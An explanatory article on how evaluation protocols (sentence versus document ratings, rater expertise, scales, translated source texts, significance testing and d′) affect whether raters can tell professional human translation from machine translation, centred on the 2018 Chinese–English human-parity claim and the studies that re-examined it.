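# How Evaluation Protocols Affect Raters' Ability to Tell Human from Machine Translation

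## How people rate translations, and the claim of human parity

Human judgement remains the standard way to evaluate machine translation systems. Automatic metrics are cheaper, but the common ones score a translation by its similarity to a human translation of the same text, and a sentence can have several good translations that look quite different from each other.

The same two translations may be rated clearly different or tied, depending on whether raters read single sentences or whole articles, which scale they use and who they are. Together, these choices make up the evaluation protocol. They mattered less when machine translation was poor. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, grant that inexperienced raters who give isolated sentences a single score can provide a useful signal about bad translations. As translations improve, that signal risks being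 lost in the raters' noise and bias.

### What makes up a protocol

Anyone who runs such an evaluation has to settle these points:

- Source texts: the subject and style, and also the language in which the author wrote. A text that is already a translation tends to be simpler than an original, and so probably easier for a machine.
- The experimental unit, which is the piece of text that receives one judgment: a sentence, a paragraph or a document.
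- The scale. It can be a choice between two translations, a number, or a set of marked errors.
- Raters: crowd workers who take on small paid tasks online, researchers, or professional translators.
- What the raters see next to the translation. If it is the source text, they must know both languages. If it is a reference translation (a human translation made for the test set), one language is enough, but a flawed reference will then distort the ratings.
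- Instructions, down to the wording of the question.
- Quality checks. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, replaced part of some translations with random words, so that one of them ended in "the meeting squirrels tense". A rater who scores that version no lower than the intact one is probably not reading.
- Statistics: how the researchers average the ratings, correct for strict and lenient raters, and decide whether a difference is more than chance.

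Evaluation practice is still changing. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly campaign that rates many systems and often human translations too. According to *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023), the campaign still used crowd ratings against a reference until 2023, when it switched to having professional annotators work from the source text for every language pair.

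### One sentence, two flawed translations

Take an invented German sentence: *Die Ärztin hat den Termin auf Donnerstag verschoben, weil der Patient noch Fieber hatte.* A correct translation would be "The doctor moved the appointment to Thursday because the patient still had a fever." Here are two worse ones:

- A: "The doctor moved the appointment to Tuesday because the patient still had a fever."
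- B: "The doctor moved the appointment to the Thursday, because the patient had still fever."

Translation A is in perfect English but gives the patient the wrong day, while B is clumsy but gives the right one. The two differ in both adequacy and fluency, which researchers usually separate. Adequacy, which many call accuracy, is how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is how well it reads in the target language.

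In pairwise ranking, the rater sees A and B together and picks the better one or calls a tie. The result depends on the question. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked raters who had the source text, "Which translation expresses the meaning of the source text more adequately?" They asked raters without it, "Which text is better English?" B should win on the first question and A on the second, because raters without the source text cannot tell that A has the wrong day. A ranking also does not show how much better the winner is.

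Direct Assessment (DA) measures how large the difference between translations is. Raters see one translation at a time and score it on a slider from 0 to 100. In the source-based version, they rate adequacy, which is how accurately the translation conveys the source text's meaning. Because some raters may be stricter than others, researchers convert each score to a z-score. They subtract the rater's average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that rater's scores spread. Suppose one rater, who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 20, gives translation A 50 and translation B 80. Another, who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, gives them 40 and 55. Both raters' z-scores are −1.0 for A and +0.5 for B, so they agree once their scoring habits are taken into account.

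The Scalar Quality Metric (SQM) is a short scale with described levels. Freitag and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 6 and described only the even numbers. A translation rated 6 has perfect meaning and grammar. At 4 it keeps most of the meaning and may have some grammar mistakes, at 2 it misses significant parts, and at 0 it loses nearly all the information. Of our two translations, A keeps most of the meaning and B has some grammar mistakes, so a rater could reasonably give both a 4, or give B the undescribed 5. In 2022 WMT put similar descriptions along the DA slider, a combination known as DA+SQM.

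With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) the rater gives no overall score at all. The rater marks each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, and minor if a reader would notice it but still get the meaning. The score is a weighted count of the errors, in the usual weighting:

MQM score = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors)

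Freitag and colleagues, who set these weights, added two exceptions. A minor punctuation error counts 0.1, and a segment too garbled for raters to identify individual errors counts 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is the worst possible score.

In A, "Tuesday" is a major mistranslation, so the score is 5. In B, "the Thursday" and "had still fever" are minor grammar errors and the comma is a minor punctuation error, so the score is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. Lower is better, so B wins. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score, which makes higher better. If a major error counted no more than a minor one, A would win with a score of 1. Freitag and colleagues tried major weights from 1 to 10 and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. This is a statistical reason, and it doesn't mean that anyone measured a wrong weekday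 to be five times as bad as a clumsy phrase.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories and brings back the slider. The rater marks "Tuesday" as a major error in A and the clumsy phrases in B as minor ones, then scores each translation from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view, perhaps giving A 30 and B 80. In the tutorial Kocmi and colleagues wrote for raters, a translation in which the dog "walked" outside instead of running gets 80, and one in which it "stayed inside" gets 20. They use the rater's score rather than a count of the marks because a count grows with the length of the text. The MQM formula deducts 10 points for two major errors. If the same text appeared twice, it would deduct 20, though the translation would be no worse.

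The newest variant puts several translations of the same document on one screen. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), raters mark errors in all the translations and score each in steps of five points, so they compare them and still give each an absolute score.

WMT has used many of these methods. It began in 2006 with separate scores for adequacy and fluency, adopted ranking in 2008 and replaced it with DA in 2017. The organisers used ESA in 2025, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation for the following campaign. The claim of human parity dates from the period when WMT used DA.

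### What a missing difference means

Two sets of ratings almost never have exactly the same average. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, researchers compute a p-value, the probability of observing a difference at least that large if there were no true difference. They conventionally call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. WMT uses such tests to sort systems into significance clusters, groups whose ratings do not differ significantly.

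Suppose raters compare 20 pairs of translations and prefer the human one in 12. If they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time (p ≈ 0.50). If they instead compared 200 pairs and preferred the human translation in 120, the share would still be 60 percent, but p would be about 0.006.

The smaller study found no significant difference, but this does not show that the translations were equally good. Its result is consistent with raters having no preference, but it fits a 60 percent preference for the human translation even better. A non-significant result can come from equal translations, too few ratings or overly noisy ratings, and the p-value does not distinguish between these cases. To support a claim of equality, researchers need to specify in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

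### The claim of 2018

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached the level of professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) gives an intuitive definition of human parity and a statistical one. Under the intuitive definition, a machine has achieved parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the statistical definition, it has achieved parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores for its translations of a test set and those for the human translations.

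The first definition requires a judgement that the translations are equal, while the second requires only that a study fail to find a difference between them, which is more likely when the study has fewer ratings. Läubli and colleagues noted that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the second definition does not require.

The test texts came from the WMT news set of 2017. Bilingual crowd workers rated isolated sentences by DA against the Chinese source, and they rated nine English versions of each sentence. Three came from Microsoft's research systems, each a combination of several translation models. Three involved human translators: a new translation by professionals who had instructions not to use online engines, a version in which people had corrected the output of Google Translate, and WMT's own reference translation. The remaining three came from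 existing systems. The main result pools three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences, with at least 1,827 ratings for each version:

| Cluster | Translation | Mean score (0–100) | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft research system Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| 1 | New professional human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | Microsoft research system Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Microsoft research system Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 |
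| 2 | Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | WMT's human reference translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| 4 | Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The scores for the best machine translation system and the new human translation differed by half a point on a 100-point scale. The difference was not significant, so the system had reached parity by the second definition.

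The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Hassan and colleagues collected three ratings for every annotation task, included deliberately damaged translations, and excluded raters who failed to spot them. The system developers had no access to the new human translations, and the person in charge of the evaluation software did not help build the systems. The team ran six rounds of rating with 15 raters each. Three rounds used the first sample of sentences, and the other three each used a new sample. The team also published the ratings and translations, which let others test the claim. It did not claim that the output was free of errors or that parity extended to other languages or kinds of text. When the team checked 500 sentences from Combo-6 by hand, it found wrong words in 7.6 percent of them and missing words in 5.5 percent. It reported no such count for the human translation.

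The protocol could detect some differences in quality. It sorted nine translations into four clusters and placed WMT's human reference far below the new human translation, level with a machine system. It is less clear whether it could detect a small difference between the best translations, and the separate rounds give some reason for doubt. The new human translation scored above every machine system in five of the six rounds. On the three fresh samples, its z-scores were 0.212, 0.251 and 0.254, against 0.200, 0.147 and 0.179 for the best machine system. None of these leads was significant. The results lean against parity, but only weakly, because three of the rounds reused the same sentences and nearly all the same raters.

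In the second and third rounds on the first sample, the corrected Google output shared the top cluster with the research systems and the new human translation, so it too was at parity by the same definition. With all three rounds pooled, it fell significantly below them, even though the translations were the same and only the number of ratings had changed. The pooled test probably makes the difference look a little firmer than it is, because mostly the same people scored the same sentences in each round.

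The choice of statistical test may also have hidden a difference between the human and machine translations. Every sentence had scores for all nine versions, so Hassan and colleagues could have compared human and machine sentence by sentence with a paired test, which can usually detect smaller differences. They mention such a test when they define parity, but for the clusters they followed WMT and used a rank-sum test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues also used the rank-sum test, to stay comparable with WMT, but they recommend a paired test when all systems translate the same segments.

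Whether the 2018 system was as good as a translator no longer matters much in 2026. Newer systems have overtaken it, and in the English–Japanese ratings that Zouhar and colleagues collected, at least two machine systems score above the professional human translation whichever way the raters see the texts. The 2018 study is still interesting because of its protocol. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, point out that the raters were not professional translators, that they saw sentences without the surrounding article, and that half of the Chinese source texts were themselves translations from English. All of this was normal practice. Samuel Läubli, who with two colleagues had the same translations rated again under a different protocol later in 2018, told Slator, a news site for the language industry,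 that Microsoft was not at fault. He objected to the paper's title, which he thought should have said only that bilingual people without professional training score isolated sentences from the system and from translators about the same.

That narrower statement is hard to dispute, and it leaves two explanations open. The machine may have matched the translator on these texts. Or the translator may have been better, and the protocol lacked sensitivity, meaning that its ratings did not reliably reflect a real difference in quality.

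## The 2018 experiment that tested the protocol instead of the machine

Later in 2018, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk examined whether the protocol was at fault. They used the same professional human translation and the same Microsoft system, Combo-6. Microsoft's team had trusted its protocol to judge the machine, but Läubli and colleagues assumed that professional translation was still better than machine translation, and that how well raters noticed this depended on the protocol. By comparing protocols, they hoped to "indirectly assess the accuracy of different evaluation protocols".

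Microsoft had asked whether bilingual crowd workers who score single sentences prefer the human translation. Läubli and colleagues predicted that professional translators who rank whole documents would prefer it. That changes the raters, the scale and the experimental unit, so any of the three could have caused a different result. The researchers therefore had the same professionals rank single sentences too, which let them vary the unit while keeping the scale and the type of rater the same.

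### How the experiment worked

Half the raters saw the Chinese source text and judged adequacy, while the other half saw only the English translations and judged fluency. Every rater compared the human and machine translations by pairwise ranking, both as isolated sentences and as whole news articles.

Läubli and colleagues recruited four raters for each group through ProZ, an online marketplace for freelance translators. All had good client reviews and at least three years of professional experience, with an average of 13.7 years. Each earned about $189. Two of the adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese, one of English and one of both. The fluency raters were all native speakers of English.

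The texts came from the 123 articles in the WMT 2017 test set that were originally in Chinese, which average about eight sentences each. Every rater received 55 articles and 120 sentences. As a quality check, Läubli and colleagues shuffled the words of one translation in 5 of the articles and 16 of the sentences, leaving only the first and last tenth in order. The raters whose judgments were counted missed the shuffled translation in 1 of 40 articles and 5 of 128 sentences, and each time they rated the two translations as tied. This is good evidence that they were reading the texts, but spotting shuffled words is much easier than telling two competent translations apart.

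One fluency rater did badly on the shuffled articles, so Läubli and colleagues discarded that rater's document ratings and hired a replacement. They also found that four raters, two in each group, had judged sentences from articles they had read in full. They excluded those raters' sentence ratings because the raters might have remembered the context. The document results therefore come from four raters for each question, and the sentence results from only two.

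### What the raters preferred

| Question | Unit | Human better | Tie | Machine better | Human share of untied ratings | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 19 | 103 | 45.5% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Document | 104 | 22 | 74 | 58.4% | < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 36 | 66 | 61.6% | < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Document | 99 | 57 | 44 | 69.2% | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which ignores ties. The professional raters significantly preferred the human translation in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, they judged the adequacy of single sentences, as Microsoft's crowd workers had, and slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference was not significant.

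When adequacy raters read whole documents instead of single sentences, they called about as many ties but chose the machine translation 37 percent of the time, down from 50 percent. Fluency raters chose the human translation about half the time whether they read sentences or documents. With documents, they chose the machine translation less often and called more ties, so the human share of the untied ratings rose.

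The raters often disagreed with each other. Läubli and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.32 for the fluency of documents and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three conditions, while about 0.3 is typical when people rank machine translations. Läubli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the machine translations, which made them hard to tell from the human ones, and to the lack of guidelines on which errors matter most. The raters also differed in how often they called ties. One adequacy rater never called a tie on a document, while another did so for 15 of 50.

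To find out what raters had noticed in full documents, Läubli and colleagues inspected articles where sentence ratings were mixed but document ratings strongly favoured the human translation. One was a six-sentence article about an app called 微信挪车. The human translator wrote "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine produced "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", so a reader might think the article was about three different apps. When they reported the experiment again in 2020, they added an article about a festival in Hong Kong. The machine translated the festival's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

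The examples suit the fluency condition better than the adequacy condition. A fluency rater sees only the English and has no reason to object to a single sentence about a Python Cultural Festival. An adequacy rater also has the Chinese source, so they can see from a single sentence that 微信 is WeChat, not Twitter, and need a second sentence only to notice that the translation is inconsistent. Läubli and colleagues picked these articles because the ratings fitted their explanation, so the examples show how context can help but not how often it does.

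Raters preferred the human translation more strongly on fluency than on adequacy, whether they judged single sentences or whole documents. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because earlier studies had found that neural machine translation improved fluency more clearly than adequacy. One reading is that adequacy had become the machine's strength, but they were wary of it and suggested that the raters' first language might be responsible. The machine translated more literally than the human did, and most of the adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese. English that follows the Chinese closely may have seemed more faithful to them, or less odd, than it would to other readers. The experiment cannot settle this, because the adequacy and fluency raters differed both in their native languages and in what they saw.

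### From an assumed order to a conclusion about the protocol

For adequacy, the argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that the human translation conveys the meaning of these articles better than the machine translation.
2. Have professional translators compare the two, once as sentences and once as documents.
3. With documents they prefer the human translation. With sentences they show no significant preference.
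4. By assumption there was a difference to find. The document protocol recovered the assumed order and the sentence protocol did not, so the document protocol is the more sensitive.

If this is right, Microsoft's tie is much weaker evidence of parity. Microsoft's raters may still have judged each sentence as well as anyone can without the rest of the article.

Everything depends on the first step. The same ratings lead to quite different conclusions if the assumption is false:

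| True order of adequacy | Sentence ratings (no significant preference) | Document ratings (human preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Human better | Missed a real difference | Recovered it |
| No difference | Correct | Reflected something other than adequacy, or chance |
| Machine better | Missed a real difference | Reversed the order |

In the second case, the document protocol would be at fault. Its raters might, for example, have marked the machine translation down for clumsy English when they were supposed to judge meaning. That would be a validity problem, and a stronger preference for the human translation would make it worse. A protocol that favoured human translations whatever their quality would also pass Läubli and colleagues' test.

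The ratings can therefore be evidence about the protocols if we assume the human translation is better, or evidence that the human translation is better if we know the document protocol is accurate. Using them for both is circular. Läubli and colleagues were careful to make their criticism of current practice conditional on the human translation being better. MIT Technology Review was less careful, and reported that machines "lag significantly behind humans" once raters read entire documents.

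To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need evidence about the translations that does not come from these ratings. In a 2020 study by Läubli and colleagues, a bilingual co-author classified the errors in 150 sentences, reading them in context without knowing which translation was which. The human translation had at least one error in 81 sentences and the machine translation in 118, a highly significant difference. This supports the assumption, although only one person, a member of the research team, classified the errors.

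It supports the assumption less firmly for adequacy, where the two protocols disagreed. The clearest differences were in word order, with errors in 17 machine sentences and 1 human sentence, and in ungrammatical word choice, with errors in 37 and 18. Words with the wrong meaning appeared in 48 machine sentences and 33 human ones, and content was missing from 34 and 22, but neither difference is significant on its own. Errors in names did differ significantly, appearing in 30 machine sentences and 16 human ones. So the human translation was probably better at conveying the meaning, but by a smaller margin than the total suggests.

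A larger study suggests the same. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, objected that the 2018 experiment had few raters and low agreement, and that ranking was an outdated method. They had crowd workers score the same translations by DA, one sentence at a time but in the order of the article. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 averaged 76.5, a significant difference over roughly 900 different passages. When the same workers scored whole documents, the human translation still scored higher, at 78.9 to 76.0, but the difference was not significant.

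Sentences in context recovered the assumed order and whole documents did not. Someone who applied the four steps mechanically would conclude that whole documents are the less sensitive unit, the opposite of the 2018 finding. Graham and colleagues instead attribute the tie to the small number of documents, about 110 for each translation. Researchers have to check that both protocols had enough ratings to detect the difference before they attribute a tie to the unit.

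### Testing the difference between the conditions

There is also a statistical gap between the third step and the fourth. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the conditions differ, because the difference between the two results need not itself be significant (Gelman, 2005, *The difference*).

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) works through an example in which two identical experiments give p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and p = 0.005, which they would call strong evidence. The results lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. Because both results are uncertain, the standard error of the difference between them is √2, or about 1.41. The gap is therefore only about 1.1 times its standard error, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

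To test the difference directly, one compares the human translation's share of untied ratings in the two conditions:

z = (p_doc − p_sent) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_doc + 1/n_sent) ]

Here p_doc and p_sent are the two shares, n_doc and n_sent are the numbers of untied ratings, and p is the share when both sets are pooled. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Läubli and colleagues did not report this test, so the calculations below are new and use their published counts.

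For adequacy, the shares are 104/178 = 0.584 and 86/189 = 0.455, and the pooled share is 0.518. The difference of 0.129 has a standard error of 0.052, so z ≈ 2.5 and p ≈ 0.01. For fluency, the shares are 0.692 and 0.616, which gives z ≈ 1.4 and p ≈ 0.16. Only the adequacy difference, which is the central contrast, is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level, although raters preferred the human translation in both fluency conditions.

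This calculation treats all ratings as independent, but several people judged the same texts, and each person judged many. The 2018 paper describes a single sample of 55 documents, of which 50 were intact, so the 200 document ratings for adequacy would be four ratings of each of 50 articles. (The 2020 paper mentions two separate sets of documents, but the published majority votes fit 50.) If each article counts as one vote for the translation most of its raters preferred, the human translation wins 25 articles, the machine wins 16 and 9 are ties. A sign test on 25 wins out of 41 gives p ≈ 0.21. This test is too pessimistic, because it counts a narrow majority as much as a unanimous one, but the preference for human translation in the document-level adequacy ratings is still less secure than "p < 0.05" implies.

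The adequacy result also depends on which ratings are counted. The z of 2.5 comes from comparing four people's document ratings with two people's sentence ratings. With only the two raters whose ratings count in both conditions, the human translation wins 49 of 85 documents (57.6 percent). That share is almost the same as before, but z falls to 1.9 because there are fewer ratings. Restoring the excluded sentence ratings instead gives the human translation 184 of 363 sentences and a z of 1.7. Neither result is significant. For fluency, restoring the excluded ratings raises z from 1.4 to 2.1, with the human translation winning 198 of 336 sentences.

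Because the result shifts with the selection of raters, it helps to look at each person separately. Seven raters have usable ratings for documents and published ratings for sentences:

| Rater | Question | Human share, sentences | Human share, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Adequacy | 41.6% | 48.0% |
| F | Adequacy | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| G* | Adequacy | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| H* | Adequacy | 59.1% | 57.4% |
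| A | Fluency | 58.3% | 69.0% |
| C* | Fluency | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| D* | Fluency | 56.8% | 66.7% |

*Läubli and colleagues excluded this rater's sentence ratings because of the overlap with documents.

Six of the seven raters favoured the human translation more strongly when they read documents. The average increase is 9 percentage points, and a paired t-test with one value per rater gives p ≈ 0.01. This is better evidence than the pooled comparison because it compares each rater with themselves and doesn't treat one rater's many ratings as independent. The result still depends on one small set of articles. If the overlap had any effect, it probably made the starred raters' sentence ratings more like their document ratings, so the increase looked smaller. For the four adequacy raters alone, the average increase is 8 points and not significant.

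The experiment gives fairly good evidence that these raters preferred the human translation more strongly when rating documents than when rating single sentences. The more dramatic finding, that professionals see a difference in adequacy with documents but not with sentences, depends more on which ratings one counts.

### A common measure of sensitivity

Shares of wins are easy to read but awkward to compare with results from other tasks. Psychologists who study how well people distinguish two kinds of stimuli, such as a faint tone and silence, use a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d prime"). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define it as the distance between the average impressions the two stimuli make, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell them apart.

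The same idea works for a choice between two translations. Suppose each translation gives the rater an impression of quality that varies randomly from item to item, with a standard deviation of 1. The human translation's average impression is higher by d′. The rater picks whichever translation makes the better impression on that occasion. The difference between the two impressions then averages d′, but it varies more than either impression alone, with a standard deviation of √2. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same factor for experiments in which an observer has to say which of two stimuli contained the signal. The human translation therefore wins with probability

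share of wins = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below it. Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(share of wins).

The share for document adequacy is 0.584. Φ⁻¹(0.584) is 0.213, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a d′ of 0.30. For comparison, a d′ of 1 corresponds to winning 76 percent of the time, and a d′ of 2 to 92 percent.

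This calculation ignores ties, which is a drawback when raters in one condition call many more of them than in another. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe a model for paired choices with a "no difference" option. It has a second parameter for ties, which one can think of as the smallest difference that makes the rater choose. Fitting this model to the published counts gives slightly different values:

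| Condition | d′ from untied ratings | d′ with ties in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Adequacy, documents | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Fluency, sentences | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Fluency, documents | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The conditions rank in the same order either way. All the values are small. Even in the best condition, raters chose the machine in nearly a third of untied cases.

A higher d′ for documents could come from length rather than context, because an article of eight sentences gives the rater eight chances to notice a difference. If the sentences contributed independent evidence and the rater weighed it all perfectly, d′ would grow by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. That would raise the value for fluency from 0.42 to about 1.2, well above the 0.71 that the raters reached, so length alone could account for the fluency result. It can't account for the adequacy result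 in the same way, because d′ for single sentences was at or below zero, and multiplying it by √8 would not make it positive.

The negative value for the adequacy of sentences needs a different explanation from the small positive ones. When a protocol loses sensitivity, d′ moves towards 0 because raters who cannot see a difference guess and choose each translation half the time. It falls below 0 only if raters choose the supposedly worse translation more than half the time. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to chance or to observers mixing up the responses. A professional translator is unlikely to click on the wrong translation repeatedly, but translation ratings allow two other causes. The raters may consistently reward something other than quality, such as a literal style, or the assumed order of quality may be wrong. The order cannot be wrong in experiments with tones and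 silence, because the experimenter controls which is which.

The d′ of −0.16 could be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval, again treating the ratings as independent, runs from about −0.42 to 0.09, which includes zero but makes a useful degree of sensitivity unlikely. The negative sign comes entirely from rater E, who preferred the machine translation 59 times and the human translation 42 times. Rater F chose each 44 times. With the two excluded raters restored, d′ is 0.02. Four raters who could not tell the translations apart would produce about that value, but so would a group in which some people prefer literal translations and others dislike them.

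## Choosing translations whose order of quality is known

To compare protocols, Läubli and colleagues first had to assume which translation was better. Every test of this kind starts with a known ordering, which means the researchers have ranked the translations by quality, or can defend assuming a ranking, before any rater sees the texts.

The ordering has to be right, and the difference also has to be small enough to challenge the raters. Any protocol will put a good translation above gibberish, so a test with gibberish can't separate good protocols from poor ones. Unfortunately, people are surest of the order when the difference is large. The usual contrasts strike this balance in different ways:

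| Contrast | Why the order should hold | What can upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional against machine translation | The professional understands the text and can check the work | A machine that is as good or better, a careless translator, source texts that suit machines |
| Two human translators of different skill | Training, experience, an extra round of revision | A skilled person can still produce a poor translation |
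| Strong against weak machine system | Large differences that recur across texts and campaigns | Systems that do well only in some languages or only on automatic metrics |
| Two translations that a more careful protocol has ranked | Better raters, more time, more context | The careful protocol may share the faults of the one under test |
| A good translation against a copy with planted errors | The copy is the same text with something made wrong | Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones |

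### Source texts that are already translations

Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's 2018 test were translations of English articles. WMT's translators had produced them because WMT saved money by using the same pairs of texts for both translation directions. Microsoft's system and its professional translators then translated these sentences back into English.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, checked whether the translated Chinese was simpler, which would have helped the machine. They compared the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) in equally long samples of the two halves and found that it was 13 percent higher in the text originally written in Chinese.

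They then had five raters, two professional translators and three language technology researchers, rank three English translations of each sentence: Microsoft's professional translation, its system Combo-6, and Google Translate. The raters worked through 49 articles in order and saw the neighbouring source sentences. Toral and colleagues converted the 6,675 pairwise judgments into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates strength from wins and losses. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Combo-6 scored 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences originally written in English, Combo-6 scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that was not significant. However, only eight of the articles were originally in English, and they were much longer than the others, so some of the change could be due to the articles themselves.

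Microsoft's own ratings show the same pattern. Graham and colleagues split them by the language in which the author wrote:

| Translation | Chinese originals | Chinese translated from English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New professional translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | +2.9 |
| WMT's reference | 61.1 | 63.0 | +1.9 |
| Google output corrected by people | 64.1 | 70.3 | +6.2 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | +9.5 |
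| Sogou | 56.2 | 68.8 | +12.6 |
| Google Translate | 48.5 | 60.0 | +11.5 |

Microsoft's tie between the professional translation and Combo-6 was an average of two opposite results. The professional translation led by 2.8 points on original source texts and trailed by 3.8 points on translated ones.

In the half that began as English, WMT's "reference translation" is the original English article. The raters scored it almost 11 points below Combo-6, presumably because they were judging how well it conveyed a Chinese text that was itself an imperfect translation of that article.

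A native speaker who examined the Chinese text for Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors or mistranslated names in most sentences. One English original read "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover". In the Chinese version, a wrong verb implies that the loft is carrying out the makeover. Microsoft's human translator rendered this as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", and the machine translation system Combo-6 rendered it as "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professional raters reasonably preferred the machine translation.

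Translated sources can therefore change which translation is better. A researcher who still assumes that the human translation is better will blame the protocol when raters correctly prefer the machine translation.

The split is based on only 92 original sentences and 89 translated ones, each with about nine ratings per translation. In Graham and colleagues' head-to-head shares, the professional translation outscored Combo-6 on about 55 percent of the 92 originals, and a sign test on that share gives p ≈ 0.35. Toral and colleagues used more of Microsoft's ratings and found the human translation significantly ahead in a model of the Chinese originals alone.

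Translated sources do less harm to comparisons between machines. In the WMT campaigns of 2017 and 2018, nearly every system scored higher on them than on original sources, by an average of 1.7 points for Russian to English and 18 points for English to Latvian. But their order mostly stayed the same. Human ratings of the systems on translated and original sources correlated at 0.86 or more in every comparison except Turkish to English in 2018, where the correlation was 0.70.

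WMT has used only original source texts since 2019, but human translators and systems can still start from material of unequal quality. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems in the speech part of the campaign received videos with automatic transcripts. For Czech, the human translators worked from transcripts that people had corrected. If the human translation of such texts is rated higher, the better transcript may be the reason.

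### One human translation is not like another

Whether a system reaches parity under Hassan and colleagues' definition depends on which human translations the researchers choose. On the Chinese originals, Combo-6 scored below the new professional translation but above WMT's reference.

Läubli and colleagues studied this in 2020 by ordering a second translation of the Chinese originals from another agency, whose service included a check by a native English speaker. The editing for fluency was so aggressive that it removed content. A co-author classified the errors in 150 sentences and found content missing from 62 in the edited translation, 22 in Microsoft's human translation and 34 in the machine translation. In the edited translation, for example, a sentence about recent meetings between the retailer Suning and Apple lost the word "recently". In most other categories, the edited translation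 had about as many errors as Microsoft's human translation and fewer than the machine translation. The totals over all categories were 129 for Microsoft's human translation, 177 for the edited one and 237 for the machine translation.

Professional translators then compared the translations in pairs, as in 2018. The table shows how often the first-named translation won when the raters did not call a tie, calculated from the published percentages:

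| Comparison | Adequacy, sentences | Adequacy, documents | Fluency, sentences | Fluency, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human over machine | 45.5% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| Edited human over machine | 57.4% | 54.9% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| First human over edited human | 63.4% | 70.3% | 53.2% | 43.6% |

Raters found the first human translation significantly more adequate than the edited one, but found no significant difference in fluency. Researchers who use a known ordering therefore have to specify which aspect of quality it applies to.

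The edited translation also complicates the 2018 conclusion about documents. Raters preferred the first human translation to the machine's for adequacy more often when they compared documents than when they compared sentences, by 13 percentage points. They preferred the edited translation slightly less often with documents. The advantage of documents for adequacy may therefore be specific to one human translation. Läubli and colleagues write that raters did not prefer the edited translation to the machine's on adequacy. The document result is consistent with this (p ≈ 0.2), but the same sign test on the published sentence percentages gives p ≈ 0.008.

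The sentence ratings for adequacy are even circular. The first human translation beat the edited one, the edited one beat the machine translation, and the machine translation narrowly beat the first human translation. If all three lay on a single scale of quality, the d′ values for the first two results would add up, and the first human translation should have beaten the machine translation about 70 percent of the time. It actually did so 45.5 percent of the time. The machine translation's narrow win was not significant and came from only two raters, so the circular result may be due to chance. Researchers still have good reason to include a third translation, because they cannot notice such a contradiction when they compare only two.

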